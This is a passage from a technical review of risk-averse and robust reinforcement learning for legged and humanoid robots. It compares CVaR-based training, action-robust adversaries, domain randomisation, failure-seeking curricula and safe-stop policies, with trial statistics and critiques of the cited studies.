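| Comparison | Successes out of 20 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, α = 0.25 against PPO | 14 and 6 | 0.03 |
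| Ramp, α = 0.05 against PPO | 11 and 6 | 0.20 |
| Grass, α = 0.05 against PPO | 17 and 11 | 0.08 |

Only α = 0.25 on the ramp is clearly better than PPO by the usual standard of 0.05, and that standard makes no allowance for several comparisons. The test also treats the policies as given. Zeng and Dixit appear to have deployed one trained network per setting, and Pankov's simulated walkers showed how much stability can vary between networks with the same objective. (Another published figure must be wrong if the grass trials ended at 80 seconds. PPO's time upright has a mean of 64.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 36.0, but times between 0 and 80 seconds with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 33.)

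The causes of failure are more informative than the percentages. On the ramp, PPO lost its balance after unexpected contacts, while the α = 0.25 policy mostly failed by drifting off the side. The most cautious policy, α = 0.05, took shorter steps, and in 6 of its 9 failures it was unable to climb. The α = 0.25 policy is better if the robot has to reach the top, but α = 0.05 is the safest if stopping on the ramp counts as safe, because then at most 3 of its 20 trials went badly, against as many as 14 for PPO.

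At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the α = 0.05 policy stopped advancing on the ramp. It also stopped on the grass when a hidden cone trapped a foot. The α = 0.25 policy took larger steps and got over the cones. The PPO policy moved faster but tended to lose its balance when a foot hit a cone or when walking down the ramp.

### Stopping in front of a step

Schneider and colleagues had seen the same behaviour on ANYmal. Their algorithm, DPPO, combines PPO with a distributional critic and gives a single network the risk setting as an input, so an operator can change the setting while the robot walks. They trained with the Wang measure over parameters from −1.5 to 1.5. At the most cautious setting, an outcome with a probability of 0.10 is weighted as if its probability were 0.59.

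They commanded the robot to walk up steps 27 and 41 cm high at 1.2 m/s. Each trial ended in a refusal, in which the robot made no attempt, in a failed attempt or in a success. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
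| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

(The text assigns eight trials per policy to the high step and seven to the low one, but the percentages only fit the reverse. The hardware table also labels the cautious policy −1.5, although positive values mean caution everywhere else in the paper.)

No policy could climb the 41 cm step, so stopping was the right response. The cautious policy stopped in six of seven trials and the neutral one never did, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.005). On the 27 cm step, the risk-seeking policy succeeded most often, in five of eight trials compared with one of eight for the neutral policy. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an obstacle can require a committed, forceful movement, which a cautious policy is less likely to make. A failed attempt isn't necessarily a fall, and Schneider and colleagues don't count falls separately.

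Results were similar on a simulated obstacle course. The cautious policy walked slowly down stairs with 25 cm steps and stayed upright on every attempt, while the risk-seeking policy fell on most. But the cautious policy wouldn't cross a barrier 55 cm high or step into a pit 85 cm deep. The risk-seeking policy usually got over the barrier but often crashed in the pit.

Schneider and colleagues also measured early terminations, the closest thing in their study to a fall rate. They placed 72 simulated robots on each patch of terrain, facing in different directions, and commanded them to walk at 1 m/s. As risk aversion increased, fewer episodes ended early, but the robots followed the commanded speed less accurately. This is direct evidence that a risk-averse objective can reduce failures in a walking robot. However, they trained each method only once, and their test simulator was deterministic,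 so the results cover difficult ground but not random disturbances.

The risk measure mattered a great deal, and the version trained with CVaR had the lowest returns of all the DPPO variants. Schneider and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable when the objective leaves out part of the distribution. Groom and colleagues later had the same trouble with CVaR on their mobile manipulator.

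They also tried to make the robot cautious by changing the reward in ordinary PPO. One version scaled the reward for following the commanded speed by a factor between 0 and 2. At 0, the robot learned to stop walking. The other version applied the Wang measure to the individual reward terms and had much lower returns than DPPO. Neither version included the simplest change, a larger penalty for falling.

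### Loads, shoves and drops

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest gains on any legged robot, though the detailed results come from simulation. Its method, RALL, trains the Unitree Aliengo, a quadruped of about 21 kg, at α = 0.5. Like DPPO, RALL uses PPO with a distributional critic.

To create risk in training, Shi and colleagues added rare random penalties to the reward. On each step where the body tilts too far or a joint exceeds a limit on speed, acceleration or torque, the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing between 20 and 150 points. They argue that such rare penalties hardly affect the average return but strongly affect the worst cases. The penalties can't do both at α = 0.5, because CVaR at this level can at most double the weight of any outcome. With γ = 0.99, a robot that broke all five limits on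 every step would lose 4.7 points of discounted return on average and at most 9.4 points of CVaR, while perfect speed tracking earns about 500. The critic probably learned much more about risk from the random shoves and rough terrain in training.

The advantage formula in RALL and DPPO weakens the caution further. Training compares what happened with what the critic expected, through the difference

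r + γV_α(s′) − V_α(s)

where V_α is the risk-adjusted value, and adds up these differences over the following steps with shrinking weights. With Shi and colleagues' settings, the weights shrink by a factor of about 0.94 per step. Rewards over roughly the next 17 steps, a third of a second, therefore enter at face value, and only the later future enters mainly through CVaR. If chance decides within that time whether the robot falls, the algorithm averages the two outcomes in the ordinary way.

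In the tests, the simulated robot carried either a 2 kg ball that rolled in a container or a 4.5 kg robot arm that was locked or moving. Some runs also pushed the robot with a force of 100 newtons for 50 of every 300 steps. If the legs didn't resist, one second of this force would change the speed of a robot of this weight by nearly 5 m/s, while the shoves in training changed it by at most 1 m/s. The table shows the share of the full episode for which the robot stayed up. The second figure in each cell is for the best of three rival methods: ordinary PPO, PPO with wider domain randomisation, and RMA, which estimates the robot's surroundings from its recent movements.

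| Load | Flat | Flat, with pushes | Rough | Rough, with pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 0.96 / 0.54 | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.19 |
| Locked arm | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.15 |
| Moving arm | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.22 |

RALL lasted longest in all twelve conditions. It also landed safely in 92.7 per cent of attempts to walk off a platform 0.4 m high, against 43.5 per cent for RMA and 14.4 per cent for PPO. The advantage was much smaller at 0.45 m, where RALL's success rate dropped to 30.5 per cent and RMA's to 21.4 per cent.

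It is unclear how much of this comes from risk aversion. None of the baselines was RALL with α = 1, which would have removed only the risk aversion and kept the penalties and the distributional critic. The baselines also look weak, since all of them fell early on flat ground with a 2 kg ball and no pushes. Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that a distributional critic doesn't improve returns by itself, since risk-neutral DPPO averaged 27.62 and PPO 27.86, with ten policies each. But they didn't test those policies with loads or pushes. Shi and colleagues also don't report how fast the robots walked in the load tests, so the robots may have survived long partly because they stood still.

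Recordings of the real Aliengo show it recovering from shoves and from a missed step, but they come with no trial counts and no numerical comparison with another policy. They show that the policy works outside the simulator, but not that risk aversion made it more robust.

### Choosing how cautious to be

The best level of caution changed with the terrain in all of these studies. With DPPO, a human operator chooses the level. A beginner could steer the robot at a cautious setting, and an expert could switch to a bolder one when the robot reaches a step it can climb.

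Shi and colleagues automate the choice with the critic's interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted return. When the gap is wide, the robot switches from a risk-neutral policy to the cautious one. Over 500 runs on a simulated track with easy and difficult sections, the switching robot had higher returns at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles than robots with a fixed policy. Shi and colleagues preferred this range to the variance because outliers affect it less, but a rare fall is an outlier, so the range can miss the kind of risk that CVaR at a small α is meant to catch. For example, the fast gait compared earlier falls one time in ten, yet its interquartile range is zero because both percentiles are 5,000 points.

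Zeng and Dixit let the robot learn from experience with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. The options are the trained policies. After each short trial, the algorithm gives every policy a score:

average reward + √(2vL/N) + 3BL/N

N is the number of times the policy has run, v the variance of its rewards, B the range of possible rewards and L a term that grows slowly with the total number of trials. On each trial, the algorithm runs the policy with the highest score. The last two terms of the score are large for a policy that has run only a few times, so the algorithm tries every policy before it settles on one.

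In seven trials per setting, the bandit settled on a policy within 5,000 time steps, a little under two minutes of walking, for both flat ground (PPO) and the ramp (α = 0.25). On grass, it discarded α = 0.05, the policy that had stayed upright most often, and selected PPO and α = 0.25 almost equally often.

The reward explains this, because the α = 0.05 policy earned 1.01 points a second on grass, less than the other two, and the reward contains no fixed penalty for a fall. The length of the bandit's trials probably made it worse. Each lasted ten time steps, or a fifth of a second, so the bandit compared how fast the policies earned reward and not how long they kept earning it. If the published rates cover only the time before a fall, multiplying them by the average time upright gives about 78 points per full grass trial for α = 0.05, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for PPO. The cautious policy might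 therefore have won if the bandit had compared full trials, even without a penalty for falling. With such short trials, a fall can also be attributed to the wrong policy if one policy causes a stumble and another is in control when the robot hits the ground.

Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit doesn't account for the risk of failure and so doesn't favour safer policies with lower rewards. It also assumes that each policy's average reward stays constant, which is false for a robot that walks from pavement onto grass.

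### Caution in the choice of training ground

A risk measure can also help without changing the objective. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary average return as the objective and use CVaR only to decide where the simulated robot practises. A separate critic predicts a safety cost for severe tilting, legs folded too close to the body, and contacts of the thighs or lower legs. The robot then trains more on the terrain and disturbances where the worst 5 per cent of predicted costs are highest.

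The hardware trials of the new curriculum are larger than those of any risk-averse objective. ANYmal crossed an open step 25 cm high 300 times with each method, 100 times for each of three training seeds. A shank hit the step in 10.7% of crossings with the new curriculum, 25.7% with the standard one and 29.0% with one that favours terrain where the robot is improving quickly. On a staircase, shanks hit the steps in 33 of 50 trials with the standard curriculum and in none with the new one, at practically the same walking speed. The robot completed all 50 trials with the new curriculum and 49 with the standard one, so it didn't reduce collisions by stopping.

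The method reduced the contacts counted in the safety cost, which excluded foot scuffs, but it may have shifted some contacts to the feet. On the open step, the feet scuffed the ground 29.0 times per 100 crossings, twice as often as with the second competing method.

It isn't certain that guiding a legged robot's training by the worst cases works better than guiding it by the average. In simulation, where an episode failed if the torso hit something, training guided by CVaR (the mean of the worst predicted costs) led to a success rate of 93.05 per cent, compared with 90.40 per cent for training guided by the mean predicted cost. The difference of 2.66 points had a standard deviation of 2.96 across the six seeds, which gives a p-value of about 0.08.

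Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested whether the critic's predicted risk matched actual danger. The tenth of states with the highest predicted risk had 6.9 times the overall rate of torso collisions in the next two seconds. This is good evidence that the tail of a learned distribution can identify physically dangerous states, at least when the critic learns from a safety cost in a simulator with varied terrain, neither of which risk-averse SDPG has.

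### Humanoids

No published study appears to have trained a humanoid robot to maximise a risk-averse measure of its return. Two studies from 2026 use related methods on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 body joints.

Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026), in *QTOP*, train it to copy recorded human movements. Their critic learns a distribution of returns, and the actor learns partly from a rank:

2(u − ½)

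where u is the share of predicted returns that lie at or below the actual one. The rank runs from −1 for the worst outcomes to 1 for the best, whatever the number of points lost. A disastrous fall therefore counts hardly more than an ordinary bad run, which is nearly the opposite of CVaR, and the stated objective is still the average return.

The full method reduced the average position error by 8 and 13 per cent compared with standard PPO on two sets of movements. A distributional critic used only for its mean reduced the error by 4 and 6 per cent compared with PPO using the same optimiser. Each figure comes from two training runs, and none of them measures falls. But they show that a distributional critic can reduce a legged robot's position error without risk aversion, which is another reason to want a risk-neutral version of RALL.

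*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit on safety violations instead of weighting the worst returns. A humanoid trained this way learned to squat and crawl within a height limit, while one trained with plain PPO on the same task reward did not. In whole-body control, the method broke the safety rules much less often than plain PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. PPO with a penalty for violations was about as safe and performed about as well, provided the penalty was the right size.

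## Would risk-neutral training with added noise or an adversary do as well?

Singh and colleagues compared their risk-averse walkers with a risk-neutral policy trained without the test noise. The obvious alternative is a risk-neutral policy trained with that noise. An engineer who knows how the motors err can add the same errors to the simulator and maximise the average return there. A risk-averse policy can then get a higher average return under that noise only if the risk-neutral training failed to find the best policy.

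For the two gaits compared earlier, strong enough motor noise makes even risk-neutral training select the cautious one. Suppose milder noise multiplies both fall rates by 1.4. The fast gait now falls in 14 runs out of 100, but risk-neutral training still selects it because it averages 4,370 points, against 4,251 for the cautious gait. A risk-averse objective selects the cautious gait, whose CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3,810, against 500 for the fast gait. If the noise is known, risk aversion can therefore improve the worst runs but not the average. Bisi and colleagues' Walker results fit this, since the noise was the same in training and testing and risk aversion lowered both the variance and the mean.

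Risk aversion might also protect against unforeseen noise. One could test this by training risk-averse and risk-neutral policies with the same action noise and then exposing both to a different kind. The quadruped studies come closest to this test, because PPO and the risk-averse methods were trained in similarly randomised simulators, but their results were mixed. Other methods are designed to give the same protection while keeping average return as the objective.

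### An adversary that interferes with commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train a policy against an adversary that tampers with its commands. In the probabilistic version, the adversary replaces the command with one of its own with probability ρ and otherwise leaves it alone. In the noisy version it shifts every command, so that the body receives

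(1 − ρ)a + ρb

where a is the policy's command and b the adversary's. (Tessler and colleagues write α for ρ, but it is not the risk level of CVaR. Their α = 0 means no adversary at all.) They liken the probabilistic version to sudden pushes and the noisy one to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

The policy maximises its average return against the worst adversary. It is pessimistic about the adversary but averages over luck in the ordinary way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the equation for the best achievable value in the probabilistic version:

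V(s) = (1 − ρ) × max over a of Q(s, a) + ρ × min over b of Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) is the reward for an action plus the expected value of the next state. Suppose that in one posture the best command leads to 3,000 more points, while the worst makes the robot fall and leads to only 500. With a weight of ρ = 0.1 on the worst command, this posture is worth 2,750 points. A steadier posture, where the best command leads to 2,900 points and the worst to 2,700, is worth 2,880. The policy therefore steers the robot towards postures where even the worst command does little harm.

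Because the two terms are separate, each player can choose the best action for itself, and a deterministic policy is optimal. This isn't always true in the noisy version. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single action between −1 and 1 and a reward equal to its square. If the policy always plays 1, an adversary with ρ = 0.1 plays −1 and the reward is 0.64. If the policy picks 1 or −1 at random, the adversary can't reliably push the other way, and the average reward is at least 0.81.

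### What the adversary's power covers

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version is a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set contains every transition kernel that follows the policy's command with probability 1 − ρ and some other command with probability ρ, with the rewards changed to match. The designer only has to choose ρ, which defines these kernels. The set is rectangular, like the one for nested CVaR.

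This guarantee suits motor faults better than CVaR's guarantee, whose adversary can only reweight outcomes that already occur in training. An action adversary can issue commands that the policy would never give, so it can cause new outcomes even in a deterministic simulator. The policy's value against this adversary is a lower bound on its average return when its commands are randomly replaced with any probability up to ρ, however the replacement commands arise. In a 1,000-step episode at ρ = 0.1, this covers about 100 wrong commands.

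Additive noise differs because it changes every command a little, which amounts to replacement with probability 1. The noisy version covers additive noise only if the errors are small. At ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move a command of zero by at most 0.1, but normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 exceeds that limit in about three out of four draws.

The noisy version does cover a permanently weak motor. If the adversary always plays b = −a, the body receives (1 − 2ρ)a, so at ρ = 0.1 the guarantee covers motors that deliver as little as 80 per cent of the commanded torque. Neither independent noise nor CVaR in a deterministic simulator provides this guarantee.

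Planning for such an adversary doesn't necessarily require much more data. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm for the probabilistic version gets within ε of the best robust value after roughly SAH³/ε² episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is also the minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning when ε is small. The algorithm also computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the policy it returns. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't apply to walkers controlled by neural networks.

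### Training the two players

For continuous commands, Tessler and colleagues adapt DDPG, a risk-neutral actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. The actor μ and the adversary μ̄ are separate networks that share a critic. The actor's weights θ move up the gradient

(1 − ρ) × average of ∇_θ μ(s) × ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

and the adversary's weights move down the same expression with μ̄ in place of μ and ρ in place of 1 − ρ. In the probabilistic version, the program evaluates the slope of Q at each player's own command. In the noisy version, it uses the mixed command for both. The critic's target also includes the adversary. For the probabilistic version it is

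r + γ[(1 − ρ) Q(s′, μ(s′)) + ρ Q(s′, μ̄(s′))]

so the critic learns what a state is worth when interference will continue. The convergence proof for the probabilistic version assumes exact calculations, and Tessler and colleagues describe their neural-network version as a heuristic.

They chose the settings on Hopper by trying five values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.2, with five training runs per configuration. They tested each final policy for 100 episodes with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with ρ between 0.1 and 0.15, but the noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes to its settings could alter the results greatly. They then used ρ = 0.1 for both versions on a range of MuJoCo tasks and replaced the policy's actions with random ones at increasing rates.

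In most tasks both versions earned more than DDPG under this noise and without any disturbance. The gain without disturbance means that DDPG had not reached the best risk-neutral policy and that the adversary helped training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. On Hopper it also disturbed the robot enough to replace the usual exploration noise.

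To separate these effects, they kept the adversary in the learning rule but removed it from data collection. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version needed the adversary in both places.

On InvertedPendulum the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest this may be because they had tuned the settings on Hopper, and because an adversary that is too strong may stop the policy from ever learning to balance the pole. Giving the adversary more updates than the actor also reduced performance, although in theory the order of play makes no difference in the probabilistic version. The actor received fewer updates in that test, which may explain the result.

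Tessler and colleagues tested with random replacement of actions but, like Singh and colleagues, trained no baseline with the test noise. Their experiments therefore show that an adversary can help, but not that it helps more than training with ordinary noise. They also plot returns without counting falls.

### Policies that already train under noise

Many risk-neutral algorithms add action noise during training by default. In continuous control, PPO's policy usually outputs a mean command and a standard deviation σ, and the simulator receives a random draw from that normal distribution. The average return over these draws equals the average return of the mean command under Gaussian action noise of size σ. If the finished robot uses the mean command and its motors add noise of the same size, it faces the conditions it was trained in. The PPO baselines on quadrupeds were therefore trained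 with some noise of this kind, whereas the critic in Singh and colleagues' SDPG estimated returns as if all future actions would be exact.

This practice often fades, because noise usually lowers the return and training shrinks σ. Maximum-entropy methods such as SAC (soft actor-critic) counteract this with a bonus for varied actions, the same kind of bonus that made Massiani and colleagues' walkers more stable. In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine gave such methods a worst-case interpretation in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. For a single decision with a finite set of actions, their result says

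E[r] + entropy = minimum of E[r̃] over all r̃ for which the sum of exp(r − r̃) over the actions is at most 1

The adversary chooses an altered reward r̃ and gives the least to the actions the policy uses most, so a policy that spreads its choices over several good actions loses less. This protects against changes in the reward, which are different from motor errors. A second theorem covers changes in the physics, but it requires positive rewards and training on their logarithms, which standard SAC doesn't do.

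The effect of policy noise on the commands themselves is easier to see. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, treat it as a blur. If Q(z) is the value of command z in some state, a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ earns

L(μ, σ²) = average of Q(z) over z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²

This is the formula for heat spreading from an initial temperature profile Q, with σ² as time. A ripple of frequency k in Q shrinks by the factor exp(−k²σ²/2). (Wang and colleagues omit the 2, which doesn't match their heat equation.) A ripple that repeats every 0.1 units of command keeps 95 per cent of its height when σ = 0.005, but less than 1 per cent when σ = 0.05.

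Blurring favours commands that tolerate error. Suppose Q has a narrow bell-shaped peak 1,000 points high with a width of 0.05, and a broad one 700 points high with a width of 0.5. With σ = 0.3, blurring lowers the narrow peak to about 164 points and the broad one to 600. A policy that maximises the blurred average therefore picks the broad peak, which is the better choice if the motors have noise of that size. If they have none, the policy scores 300 points less than it would at the narrow peak.

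Wang and colleagues trained a hopper to stand still, using four noise levels with five seeds each. Training worked with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. It failed with σ = 0.005, which was too little noise to smooth the jagged objective, and with σ = 5, which smoothed the objective so much that it hid the solution. In a second task, a simulated quadrotor had to hover with equal thrust from two propellers, and a slight difference in thrust made it flip. Training started from the optimal policy, but performance collapsed after one round and never recovered. Noise in training can therefore rule out a precise solution that accurate motors could execute. None of these tests added noise to the motors after training, so the evidence for robustness here is mathematical, based on how noise smooths the objective.

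### The worst simulators in a random set

Fresh noise at every step does not prepare a policy for a motor that stays weak, but domain randomisation can, because each simulated robot keeps its own faults for a whole episode. Training maximises the average return over these simulators. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, varies the mass of a humanoid's base by up to 3 kg either way, its limb masses by 20 per cent and its centre of mass by 3 cm. None of the ranges it lists changes motor strength.

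Good average performance across simulators can hide poor performance in one of them. For example, suppose four in five robots have motors like those in the original simulator, but noise in the fifth robot's motors triples the fall rate of both gaits.

| Simulators in the average | Fast gait | Cautious gait |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,370 | 4,251 |
| Ordinary motors | 4,550 | 4,265 |
| Noisy motors | 3,650 | 4,195 |

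Domain randomisation selects the fast gait, whereas maximising the average return over the worst fifth of simulators selects the cautious one. The second method combines randomisation with risk aversion by applying CVaR across simulators instead of episodes.

Rajeswaran and colleagues' EPOpt, from 2016, is an early version. It draws a new simulator for each episode and trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns. But a low return can come from a difficult simulator or from bad luck in an easy one. In the example, the fast gait falls in 14 episodes out of 100, and EPOpt would train on all 14, including the 8 in which the robot has ordinary motors.

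In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Queeney and Benosman separate the two by first averaging over luck within each possible simulator and then applying a risk measure across the simulators. They do this at every step, so the result resembles nested CVaR. Both methods can only reweight simulators that the designer included, so they share the limit of ordinary domain randomisation.

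### Training on the cases that fail

Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, go further and search for scenarios in which the current policy fails. They describe each scenario with a list of numbers, such as the time at which a motor loses power and the amount it loses. The program tests the policy on 100 random scenarios and keeps the failures. It then creates new scenarios by swapping sections of the lists between two failures and sometimes inserting a random section. Once the program has collected enough failures, it trains the policy on them and starts the search again.

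They compared this with other methods on five tasks, four of which include motor or engine faults. In a modified BipedalWalker, one joint drops to between 60 and 100 per cent of its power at a random moment. The engines of a simulated lunar lander can lose up to the same share of power. Walker and Hopper each carry a payload, and each has one joint with a torque limit between 75 and 100 per cent of normal. Both fail if the payload touches the ground, so their figures are close to a count of falls.

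The comparison includes a risk-averse adversarial method that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trains several critics and measures risk by how much they disagree. The policy avoids actions with high disagreement, while the adversary seeks them out. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios that ended in failure.

| Training method | BipedalWalker, random obstacles | BipedalWalker, weak joint | Lander, weak engine | Walker, weak joint | Hopper, weak joint |
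|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC or TD3 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Risk-averse, with adversary | 27.7 | 15.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| Action-robust, probabilistic | 11.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Action-robust, noisy | 11.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
| Genetic curriculum | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

The top row is the most relevant to the argument about known noise, because the ordinary policies appear to have trained on faults from the same random generator as the tests. They therefore represent risk-neutral training under the noise used in testing. Neither action-robust version clearly beat them on a legged robot. The risk-averse method failed far more often on the two BipedalWalker tasks and about equally often on the rest.

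The settings partly explain the noisy version's weak results. Song and Schneider used ρ = 0.05, which covers a loss of at most 10 per cent of the torque, but the test faults reached 25 or 40 per cent. An older adversarial method, which pushes the robot with external forces, failed in more than 70 per cent of scenarios on four of the five tasks. Song and Schneider attribute such failures to adversaries that make the problem too hard to learn, which is also one explanation for the InvertedPendulum result.

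The genetic curriculum had the lowest failure rate on every task, but the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. Its lead over ordinary training is clear for random obstacles and for the lander. On Walker and Hopper, the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, even with ten training runs per method. The two BipedalWalker tasks had three runs each.

Returns hardly reflected these differences. On Hopper, the failure rate was 13.0 per cent with ordinary training and 7.3 per cent with the curriculum, but average returns differed by less than 1 per cent (2,267 and 2,283 points). Reporting only returns could hide such an improvement.

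On the obstacle course, Song and Schneider also trained a policy only on randomly generated scenarios that it currently failed, without the genetic search. Its failure rate was 24.5 per cent, more than twice that of ordinary training. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent when they also swapped sections between failed scenarios, which made the training scenarios more alike. The full method had a failure rate of 4.0 per cent. They think that a policy transfers skills more easily between similar scenarios. A CVaR policy gradient also learns only from its worst episodes and does nothing to make them similar, which may be another reason such training is unstable.

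This comparison includes no method that maximises CVaR, so it can't show how CVaR training ranks against training with an adversary or a curriculum. It does show that ordinary training under the right faults is a strong baseline.

### Stopping safely and getting up again

Some recent work on humanoids leaves the walking objective alone and deals with the fall itself. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, train a separate policy that brings the Unitree G1 to a standstill on command. Two further networks judge whether a stop is still possible. One estimates the probability that the stop policy will succeed. The other learns a danger value from the equation

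V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

Here g is positive if the body is too low or too tilted, and l is positive while the robot is still moving. V is therefore zero or less only if the robot comes to rest before it reaches a dangerous posture. If either network's output indicates that the robot should not try to stop, the robot switches its motors to damping, so that they only resist motion, and sinks to the ground.

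Long and colleagues tested the stop policy in simulation from 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movement, none of which it had trained on. It succeeded in 96.4 per cent of them. Its success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 m/s, but it became unreliable between 2 and 3 m/s. In a second simulated test, they triggered stops near the riskiest moment of 59 movement clips. The danger value predicted failures well. On clips where it peaked at 0.6 or less, 9 of 510 attempts failed, compared with 45 of 50 on clips where it peaked at 0.85 or more.

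The decision rule is itself cautious. It approved only 3.89 per cent of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78 per cent of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same 179,650 states, the rule approved about 113,000 stops and rejected about 60,000 that would have worked, so the robot would go down unnecessarily in those cases. This is also a drawback of caution, but it arises only when someone orders a stop and doesn't affect the robot's normal walking speed.

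Fu and colleagues instead train one policy to walk, get up after a fall and return to the commanded speed. The reward is mainly for following commands when the robot is upright and for raising its torso when it has fallen. Training includes fallen starting positions and sudden changes of velocity that knock the robot over, with assistance that is gradually withdrawn. The policy got up in 96.80 per cent of trials from a fallen position. After pushes during walking, it recovered and resumed following its command in 96.96 per cent of trials. Fu and colleagues also demonstrated walking, running and getting up on the Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid.

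If the fast gait led to a fall in one run in ten but the robot got up 96.8 per cent of the time, about 3 runs in 1,000 would end on the ground, compared with 10 in 1,000 for the cautious gait without this skill. But quick recovery also reduces the points lost in a fall, so the fast gait can score better even under a strongly risk-averse objective, as in the earlier example. Neither the risk-averse nor the risk-neutral objective would account for damage from the extra falls unless the designer included it in the reward.
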